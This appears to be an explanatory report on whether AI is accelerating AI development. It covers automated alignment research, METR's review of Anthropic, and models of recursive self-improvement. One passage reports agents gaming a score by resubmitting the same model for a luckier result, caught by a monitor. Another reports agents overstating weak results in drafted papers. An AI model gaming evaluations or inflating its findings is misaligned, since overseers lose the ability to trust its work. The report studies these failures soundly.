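share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a score from 60% to 80% would therefore close half the gap. The researchers combined the results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. A method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall, so an agent couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easiest one.

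For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the agents had done more than learn to pass particular tests.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults, from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and revise them, while the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore did not treat this as a direct comparison.

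In another test, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. This suggests that the agents didn't need an expert to suggest a method, but both groups had read the same human literature and followed it closely. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used the same approach, which built on a 2023 paper.

In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 helped build a successor by writing training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This early version had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples, but it was working to raise the score on that audit, while production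 training also has to deal with many faults the audit did not cover.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported, but they acknowledged that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

A more basic problem is that many questions in alignment have no reliable benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research on such questions could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. Developers would then be confident that an unsafe model was safe. Failing to find a solution would be less dangerous in one respect, because people would know they didn't have one.

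Alignment also gets a small share of the resources. In a sample week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI R&D went to safety work. The share was about 12% for research that AI carried out itself. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that the company considered these figures conservative, because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

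### Research without a score

In the weak-to-strong project and the alignment study, agents could repeatedly check their progress with a numerical score. Kirgis and colleagues tested what happens without one. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and further credits for experiments to find an answer and write a paper. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

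This method avoids some of the luck in ordinary peer review. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results suggested that a repeat review would reject about half of the accepted papers. In this test, the researchers had spent months on the exact question, and the agents couldn't look up the researchers' unpublished answers.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed research directions close to those of the original authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. In both cases, the agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

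The agents also failed to use good advice. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. Many of the criticisms matched those that the human reviewers later made, but the agents mostly added caveats rather than changing the research.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The researchers plan to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

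The alignment agents used the same model, Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably has much to do with the kind of task. An agent that gets a score after half an hour of training can drop a bad idea and try another. Without a score, it has to recognize bad ideas on its own, and the agents in this test did worst at that.

Anthropic argues that this kind of judgment may matter less than it seems, because most progress in AI comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could do most of the work of building a better model even if it still could not write a good conference paper. Someone would still have to choose what to make larger and decide whether the result was better.

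### An outside look at Anthropic

In November 2026, the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. METR interviewed staff and saw internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as a research assistant. METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

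In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This agrees with Anthropic's own finding that none of its work had reached AL5.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence for these conclusions. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the speedup could show other developers how to go faster.

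## Has AI's help made AI development faster?

AI's help has probably made AI development faster, at least at Anthropic. After 11 weeks at the company, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, and that AI was the main reason. In informal polls, however, Anthropic employees estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive.

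Both figures could be right, because they measure different things. AI can speed up a single task, increase what each person produces, or speed up progress from one model to the next. A huge gain on one task may hardly change what a researcher gets done in a month, and researchers who get much more done may not improve models any faster if they have to wait longer for chips.

### Speed on a single task

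With every model it releases, Anthropic tests how much the model can speed up a small training program. The faster version must still pass the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program 4 times faster.

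The 52 measures how much faster the program ran, not how much faster Claude worked than a person. It also depends on how inefficient the program was to begin with, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup for real training. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time is probably a better guide to how much AI can improve code that engineers have already tuned. The rise from 3 to 52 is more informative than the 52 alone, because both figures come from the same test.

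Randomized trials give a better idea of how much AI helps with ordinary work. METR ran one from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers working on code they knew well. The developers submitted tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took about 20% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and a larger group. According to a summary by the blogger Dubach, it covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, making them about 1.2 times as fast. New recruits took an estimated 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI might still have slowed people down.

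METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) called these results an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping. The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those METR surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. METR concluded that the trial was missing tasks on which AI would have helped a great deal, so its estimate was probably too low. METR also had trouble measuring how long people spent on a task when they ran several agents at once. It decided to change the trial's design.

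The first trial may have had the same problem to a lesser degree. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant described withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also left out large, open-ended projects because short, well-defined tasks seemed to suit the study better. The 20% slowdown is still good evidence about the tasks developers submitted, but weak evidence about the tools of late 2026.

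### Output per person

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the figure measures the quantity of code, not its quality. The company doesn't reward engineers for writing more lines, so they have little reason to pad their code, but Claude may still use 300 lines where a person would have used 100.

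AI also does work that people would have left undone. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would probably never have given anyone four years to do it, so the fixes didn't save four years of an engineer's time.

A survey can be designed to exclude this extra work. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. METR's research had also shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

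METR (2026) surveyed people about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR measured it. This is what we'd expect if AI helps people most with their less important tasks. METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR suspected its staff had its earlier findings in mind, which would mean the answers partly reflect what people have read about AI.

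By October, Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model were reporting a 12-fold gain. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

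METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic for relying on this kind of evidence. In a May review of the company's February risk report, it objected to the size of a staff survey, the wording of its questions and Anthropic's interpretation of the results. But the reported gains have grown a lot within the same company, and at least some of that growth is probably real.

### The rate at which models improve

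The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, which allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version, which METR used to measure how quickly the company's models were improving. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). After weighing other evidence, METR estimated that the true speedup was between 1.3 and 3 times.

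Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies.

It also depends on models that the public can't test. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and METR included their scores. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speedup of about 1.7, but did not include all three models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi says he thinks the internal models refute the argument that there was one jump with Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. He was always skeptical of this argument, but acknowledged that someone looking only at public models could make it. It was reasonable before METR's report, because a single jump might come from one unusually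 large model.

Even a correct index could misrepresent progress. Its benchmarks use easily checked tasks, and the NeurIPS test showed that agents have done much worse at research without a score to guide them. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make progress in the following year look faster by comparison.

Anthropic gives another measure of acceleration, the length of the software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. It says this length now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months under the earlier trend. But the examples it gives show how much depends on the choice of models:

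- In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do tasks that take people about 4 minutes.
- A year later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do tasks of about an hour and a half.
- A year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of about 12 hours.

The length doubled about four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second. Taken alone, these three models show progress slowing. A trend fitted to many models is more reliable than one based on any three, but Anthropic's examples don't illustrate the acceleration it describes.

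### Has progress doubled because of AI?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, requires it to determine when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), progress must be at least twice as fast as the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause.

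Anthropic's statements about whether AI was speeding up AI development changed quickly in the second half of 2026. In its August risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, and he attributed this mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Later that month, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

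These statements can largely be reconciled. A company that makes 18 months of progress in a year has sped up drastically without doubling its pace. Amodei was also writing about AI in general, while the system card was about Anthropic's progress.

METR's reviewers were less sure than Anthropic that the company was still below the threshold in the summer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its investigation, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had crossed it by November.

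The index can't resolve this disagreement, because a speedup of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is compatible with either answer. The policy also compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate, so the threshold would be higher if Anthropic once had a faster period than the one METR used as its baseline.

Anthropic has conflicting incentives here. Investors may welcome evidence that it is pulling ahead, but passing the threshold is inconvenient. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that by the time it does, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. METR has less at stake. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that donations fund METR and that it takes no payment from AI companies for its work, although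 they give it free use of their models.

The speedup was larger than some specialists had expected. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Why a large gain on tasks becomes a smaller gain overall

Suppose that a project takes ten days, and someone finds a way to do one day's worth of the work instantly. The project now takes nine days, so it's only 1.11 times faster. Engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who used it to show how little a computer gains from extra processors if part of its work has to happen in sequence. If f is the share of the time that a new method affects, and s is how many times faster it makes that share, then:

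overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The first term, 1 − f, is the part of the work that takes as long as before. Here is what the formula gives for a modest speedup, for one of 52 times (the figure from Anthropic's test, used only as an illustration) and for work that AI does in no time at all:

| Share of the time affected | 4 times faster | 52 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
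| 50% | 1.6 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 14.6 | 20 |

Once AI is fast, the share of the work it does matters more than its speed. If AI does 80% of the work 52 times faster, the other 20% takes up 93% of the total time. Making AI even faster would save almost no time, but raising its share to 95% would roughly triple the overall speed.

This can explain most of the difference between the employees' answers and METR's estimate. A 12-fold gain on 55% of the work that determines how fast models improve would double the overall rate. A 4-fold gain would have to apply to two-thirds of that work to have the same effect. These calculations don't show that the employees were right, but a company whose employees work 12 times faster could well improve its models only twice as fast.

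Several parts of the work are hard to speed up:

- **Computing power.** Agents can prepare fifty experiments in a morning, but the experiments still need chips, and more of them will be waiting at any one time.
- **Training time.** If a training run takes two months, writing its code in a day instead of a week saves only six days.
- **Human review.** Anthropic itself cites its bottleneck in code review as an example of Amdahl's law.
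- **Choice of problems.** Anthropic says its employees now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, so somebody has to decide which to drop.

These limits can change. For example, Claude can make the training code more efficient, and researchers can plan the next experiment while the current one runs. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

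### Working back from the overall rate

Cotra asked how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the rate of progress. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find methods that get more out of the same computing power. AI's help with research mostly affects the methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the methods have to improve more than twice as fast for the overall rate of progress to double.

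Suppose compute and better methods each used to provide half a unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to two units a year while compute still provides half a unit, better methods must provide one and a half, three times as much as before. If better methods had originally provided two-thirds of the progress, they would need to provide 2.5 times as much. Cotra thought 2.5 to 3 times was reasonable, but used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's part in it.

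Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that these matter about equally and used a simple formula from economics, in which the rate of improvement is proportional to

√(research work × experiment compute)

If compute for experiments doesn't grow any faster, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as much research work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. She raised her estimate to about 10-fold because faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. This is close to the 12-fold gain employees reported.

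Cotra called her estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption that research work and compute matter equally. Improving methods 2.5 times as fast would take about 3.7 times as much research work if that work mattered more than compute (an exponent of 0.7 rather than the 0.5 of a square root), and about 21 times as much if it mattered less (an exponent of 0.3). The agreement between her estimate and the employees' answers therefore only weakly supports either figure.

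Unlike Amdahl's law, her formula also sets no limit on how much extra research work can speed up progress. Under Amdahl's law, if research work and experiments each take half the time, even instant research work can at most double the speed. In Cotra's formula, 52 times as much research work would make methods improve about seven times as fast. The formula assumes that extra thought can partly replace computing power. This happens to some extent, since a researcher with more time might find a bug before it ruins an expensive run, or design a smaller experiment that answers the same question. But there are probably questions that only a large experiment can answer, and nobody knows how common they are.

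### What would have happened without AI?

All this assumes that AI caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Anthropic was using more computing power than before, but the growth in that computing power had not sped up to match. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted.

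METR tentatively estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. This fits Amodei's account, in which AI's effect became large only around the summer of 2026. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would then be multiplying that pace by about 1.7.

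Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Scripps News reports that METR's team had some disagreements and uncertainty of its own.

If the trend had stayed the same, it would be just as hard to prove that AI had no effect. METR treats the period from March 2024 to October 2025 as one steady trend, although AI was writing more and more of Anthropic's code by the end. Improvements get harder to find, and companies were also adding staff and computing power to keep up that pace. AI may have been making up for some of the growing difficulty, or its help may have made no difference until late 2025.

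Suppose, for example, that each year's improvements take 1.5 times as much work as the previous year's, while the number of researchers grows by only 20%. Without AI, progress would slow by 20% a year. If AI made each researcher 25% more productive every year, this would exactly offset the slowdown, and the trend would be a straight line. The chart would show no sign of AI's help, even though progress would be slowing without it.

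Researchers could measure the effect directly by comparing Anthropic with a similar company that didn't use AI, but no leading AI company works without it. Anthropic could instead take AI away from randomly chosen teams for several months. But many developers in METR's second trial were unwilling to give up AI for even a single task, and a company competing to release the next model has much more to lose.

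## Is there a point beyond which AI improvement sustains itself?

Such a point can exist in theory. A September 2026 estimate suggests that AI development has not reached it, but the estimate relies on figures so uncertain that a plausible change in one of them would reverse the conclusion.

The basic idea needs only one number. Suppose that each improvement to an AI system leads, on average, to k further improvements of the same size. One improvement then produces k more, those produce k × k more, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is:

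1 + k + k<sup>2</sup> + k<sup>3</sup> + … = 1 / (1 − k)

When k is 0.5, the original improvement and everything that follows from it add up to twice the original improvement. When k is 0.9, they add up to 10 times the original. When k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. For Yudkowsky's self-compiling compiler, k was 0.2, so its speed settled at 1 / (1 − 0.2), or 1.25, times the original speed.

In this model, AI reaches the critical point when k reaches 1. The sum is the same whether a system modifies itself or helps build a successor, but the time needed differs greatly, because a scaffold edit can take seconds and a new model takes months.

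### The nuclear pile

In his 2008 chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and k is the average number of these that go on to split another atom. Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006, and the reaction then doubled in strength every two minutes.

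Yudkowsky concluded that an improvement that leads to 0.9994 further improvements is hugely different from one that leads to 1.0006. The physicists had added material slowly and steadily, but the result changed abruptly. He thought AI might also change abruptly, even if its design improved gradually.

The analogy illustrates the threshold but can mislead about speed. At k = 1.0006, a reaction needs about 1,155 rounds to double. Fermi's pile doubled in two minutes because each round took about a tenth of a second on average. If each round of AI improvement took four months, the same k would give a doubling time of 385 years. For AI to take off quickly after the critical point, either the rounds must be very short or k must rise well above 1. With k = 1.5 and four-month rounds, the doubling time would be about seven months.

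A pile's k also depends mainly on how people have built it, while an AI's k could fall as the AI uses up the easy improvements. Yudkowsky addressed this problem in his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* by asking how much more thinking a system can do after it uses its thinking to build better thinkers. He called this gain the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He proposed that researchers write down possible curves for these returns and check them against known cases, such as the evolution of the human brain and the progress of computer chips.

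He still thought, as in 2008, that human evolution was evidence against steeply falling returns. He also noted that human researchers had made chips faster for decades while their own brains stayed the same speed, so one could not infer from that trend what would happen if the researchers ran on the chips. But he did not arrive at a value for k.

### Bostrom's crossover

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the speed of a takeoff with a simple equation:

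rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making an AI system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each gain in intelligence requires. Bostrom used "crossover" for the point after which the system's work, rather than human work, drives most of its improvement. He thought recalcitrance might be low around human-level intelligence, for example because a system that had learned to read well could quickly absorb much of what people have written.

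We can see what happens at the crossover by splitting optimization power into two parts:

dI/dt = (h + cI) / q

Here I is the system's intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it rises, h is the effort people put in, and q is recalcitrance. The system contributes cI, where c is the effort it adds for each unit of its intelligence. The crossover comes when the two contributions are equal, at I = h/c.

Suppose that h is 10 and c is 1, which puts the crossover at I = 10. Total effort is 19 when I is 9, 20 when I is 10 and 21 when I is 11. Nothing jumps, and someone watching only the rate of progress could not tell when the system had begun to do more than half of the work. If q stays constant, intelligence follows a smooth curve the whole way:

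I(t) = (I<sub>0</sub> + h/c) e<sup>ct/q</sup> − h/c

where I<sub>0</sub> is the starting intelligence and t is time.

The crossover is also different from the critical point. If people stopped work at I = 10 and q was constant, progress would drop to half its speed and then pick up again. At I = 5 the drop would be larger, but progress would still pick up again, so the system would not have to reach the crossover to keep improving without people.

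But if improvements get harder quickly, the system can pass the crossover and still stall. When I reaches 100, the system does 91% of the work, but if q grows with the square of I, progress is about 18 times slower than it was at the crossover. We could therefore learn little about whether improvement has become self-sustaining from a report that AI now does most of the work of AI research, unless we also knew how fast the work was getting harder.

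### Doublings of software per doubling of research

Bostrom's equation is difficult to test because intelligence has no agreed unit. The same history can look like steady progress on one scale and an explosion on another. Eth and Davidson (2025) avoided this problem in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* by measuring software according to how much research it can do. They imagined AI that could do all AI research on a fixed stock of hardware. They counted software as having doubled when the same chips could produce twice as much useful thinking, either because each copy of the AI needed half the computing power or because the copies were better at the work.

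They then defined the returns to software research, r, as the number of times software doubles in quality when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the research ever done in the field. If r is 2, doubling that total makes software four times as good.

This number determines whether progress speeds up or slows down after full automation:

1. If S is the level of software and E is cumulative research effort, then S is proportional to E<sup>r</sup>.
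2. For S to double, E has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/r</sup>.
3. Since E grows by this factor every time, each doubling also takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much new research as the one before.
4. The AI does all the research, so when software doubles, so does the amount of research it can do in a month.
5. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> / 2, or 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>, times as long as the last.

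If the first doubling takes a month, the results are:

| r | Research for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 | 3 doublings |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.35 | 5 doublings |
| 1 | 2 times | 1 | 12 doublings |
| 1.4 | 1.64 times | 0.82 | No limit after 5.6 months |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 | No limit after 3.4 months |

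The critical value is r = 1. Above it, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into a few months. That is physically impossible, and Eth and Davidson expected physical limits to bring r down eventually. But they saw no good reason for those limits to lie just above the level of the first fully automated system, so progress might go very far before it slowed.

In the rows where r is below 1, progress could still be dangerous, and fast enough to feel like an explosion. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. Progress would slow from the start, but the first year would still bring about 30 doublings, or roughly five years of progress at the pace of early 2025.

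### Is r above 1?

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how many times software efficiency has doubled with how many times people's cumulative research effort has doubled. Epoch AI did this for image recognition, measuring effort by the number of people who had published in the field. Its median estimate was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a common method of optimization), 1.6 for how much data reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

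Eth and Davidson thought the true value for modern AI was higher than the image recognition figure. Epoch AI's estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training, and they reflect reductions in the compute needed for old tasks better than they reflect new abilities. Eth and Davidson thought that correcting for each of these limitations might raise the value by up to a factor of two. Their best guess for r was about 1 to 4, "though with high uncertainty".

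The conclusion depends heavily on those adjustments, because without them the image recognition range includes values both above and below 1. There is good reason to adjust upward, since a modern model clearly does things that no 2019 model could do with any amount of compute, but the size of the adjustment is a guess. The image recognition data also measures the compute needed to train models, while the number of AI researchers that can run on a given set of chips depends on the compute needed to run them.

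Computing power also grew while this research took place, so some of the progress that Epoch AI attributes to researchers may have come from having more chips for experiments. If so, its estimate of r is too high for a world in which the number of chips stays the same.

### Can more thinking replace more chips?

The most serious objection to a software-only explosion is that chips for experiments are scarce. In Cotra's formula, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of the product of research work and experiment compute. If the number of AI researchers doubles and experiment compute stays the same, the rate rises by a factor of only 1.41. Each doubling of software then takes 2<sup>1/r − 1/2</sup> times as long as the last, so r must exceed 2, rather than 1, for progress to speed up. With r at 1.4, progress would slow down.

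Eth and Davidson answer that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Effective compute for experiments would then double along with the AI workforce, and the critical value would go back to 1.

This works only if experiments on those models keep giving useful answers. Suppose researchers can't tell whether an idea will help their best model without a test nearly as large as the training run that produced the model. They would use each gain in efficiency to make the best model larger, and the tests would have to grow with it, so the number of useful experiments would stay the same. The dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments predict results at large scale.

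Developers have long been able to extrapolate some results from very small models. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better methods for the main stage of training have raised efficiency 2.5-fold a year in the largest models and only 1.5-fold in small ones. Some improvements may therefore be hard to see in a small test. The paper also cites an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs used the rest.

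Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply of chips were fixed, developers would have reason to look for methods that suit small models. Two of those colleagues, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, had earlier tried to measure how well research work can replace experiment compute, using changes in their relative prices, but the results were inconclusive.

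### An estimate for today's AI

Nine economists, led by Tom Cunningham of METR, asked how strong the feedback is now and whether it would be enough for AI progress to accelerate if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They did not assume that AI had taken over all the research.

Their method relies on elasticities. An elasticity of 2, for example, means that a 1% rise in one quantity raises another by 2%. They followed a gain around a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more effective, and more effective research improves the algorithms again. Multiplying the elasticities for the three steps gives the strength of the whole loop, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1. The product plays the same role as k in the chain.

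They filled in two of the three numbers from existing data:

- The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both had roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1. This is nearly the same quantity as r.
- The response of AI ability to efficiency came from the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model's score goes up by about 6.5 points each time the compute used to train it grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7, and they assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

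They had almost no data on how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, so they calculated how large this response would have to be for AI improvement to sustain itself. The threshold is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to make research 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 from Opus 4.7 had raised its research productivity by 15%.

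Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI had since made research four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff survey suggested, productivity would have risen by about 9% per point. The loop's strength would then be 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. By the chain formula, feedback at that strength would multiply progress by about two and a half in the long run, but it wouldn't run away.

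Cunningham and colleagues considered the fourfold figure very likely too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold. Their other inputs could change the result in either direction. They list a more recent estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. Using that figure and changing nothing else raises the return to research from 1 to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, which puts the 9% estimate above it. But research effort may be growing much faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

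The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. The 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October was twice their earlier figure. That doubling would meet the 15% condition if the new model scored no more than about five points higher, but METR gave the staff's answers little weight.

In a note on the paper (METR, 2026), Whitfill and Cunningham called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

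### Spurts that end, and loops through money

Each elasticity can change, so progress could accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues think this is likely because AI will be much better at some parts of research than at others. For instance, if a chip runs a program at half the speed the hardware allows, AI can at most double that speed. AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication addresses this kind of problem. Once AI has used up such gains, the speed of progress will depend on the parts of research that it can't improve.

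An acceleration might also be confined to certain skills. AI could become far better at finding faster algorithms, which can be tested quickly, without improving as much at work that is harder to check. The loop would continue, since it needs only the skills that improve AI, but it might have little effect on most of the economy. The gains could also spread to other skills, for example if a system built to score well on benchmarks discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

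Other feedback loops run outside the laboratory. More capable AI earns more money, which the company can spend on chips, data and further experiments. These loops add to the software loop, so the total could pass the threshold even if software alone never would. Cunningham and colleagues left them out of the estimate, partly because they would be slower. These loops also depend on politics. According to the paper, local opposition stopped at least 20 US data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

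### The researchers who think an explosion is possible

In the same month, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that governments should prepare for such an explosion. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They concluded that AI had not yet raised research productivity enough to set off an explosion but was probably getting close.

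They base their case for what would happen after full automation on newer estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculated that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be progressing ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

They discuss several things that could get in the way:

- Diminishing returns: the estimates of r suggest that these would not be enough to stop an explosion, but the data are limited.
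- Compute: the evidence is mixed. The limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.
- Data: the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that work, but in biology they may have to wait for experiments in the physical world.
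- Tasks that are hard to automate: a theoretical model suggests that an explosion is possible if automation advances quickly enough, but nobody has measured which tasks will resist it.
- Waiting time: a training run can take three months or more. Developers might improve an existing model repeatedly instead of starting again, though nobody knows how far this can go.

This is a fair list, but the paper adds less independent evidence than its authors' reputations might suggest. Eth and Davidson are among its authors, and the paper cites Cunningham and colleagues for the claim that AI has not yet reached the threshold, though their estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. The paper mainly shows that leading researchers, including some at the companies automating AI research, now take the possibility seriously.

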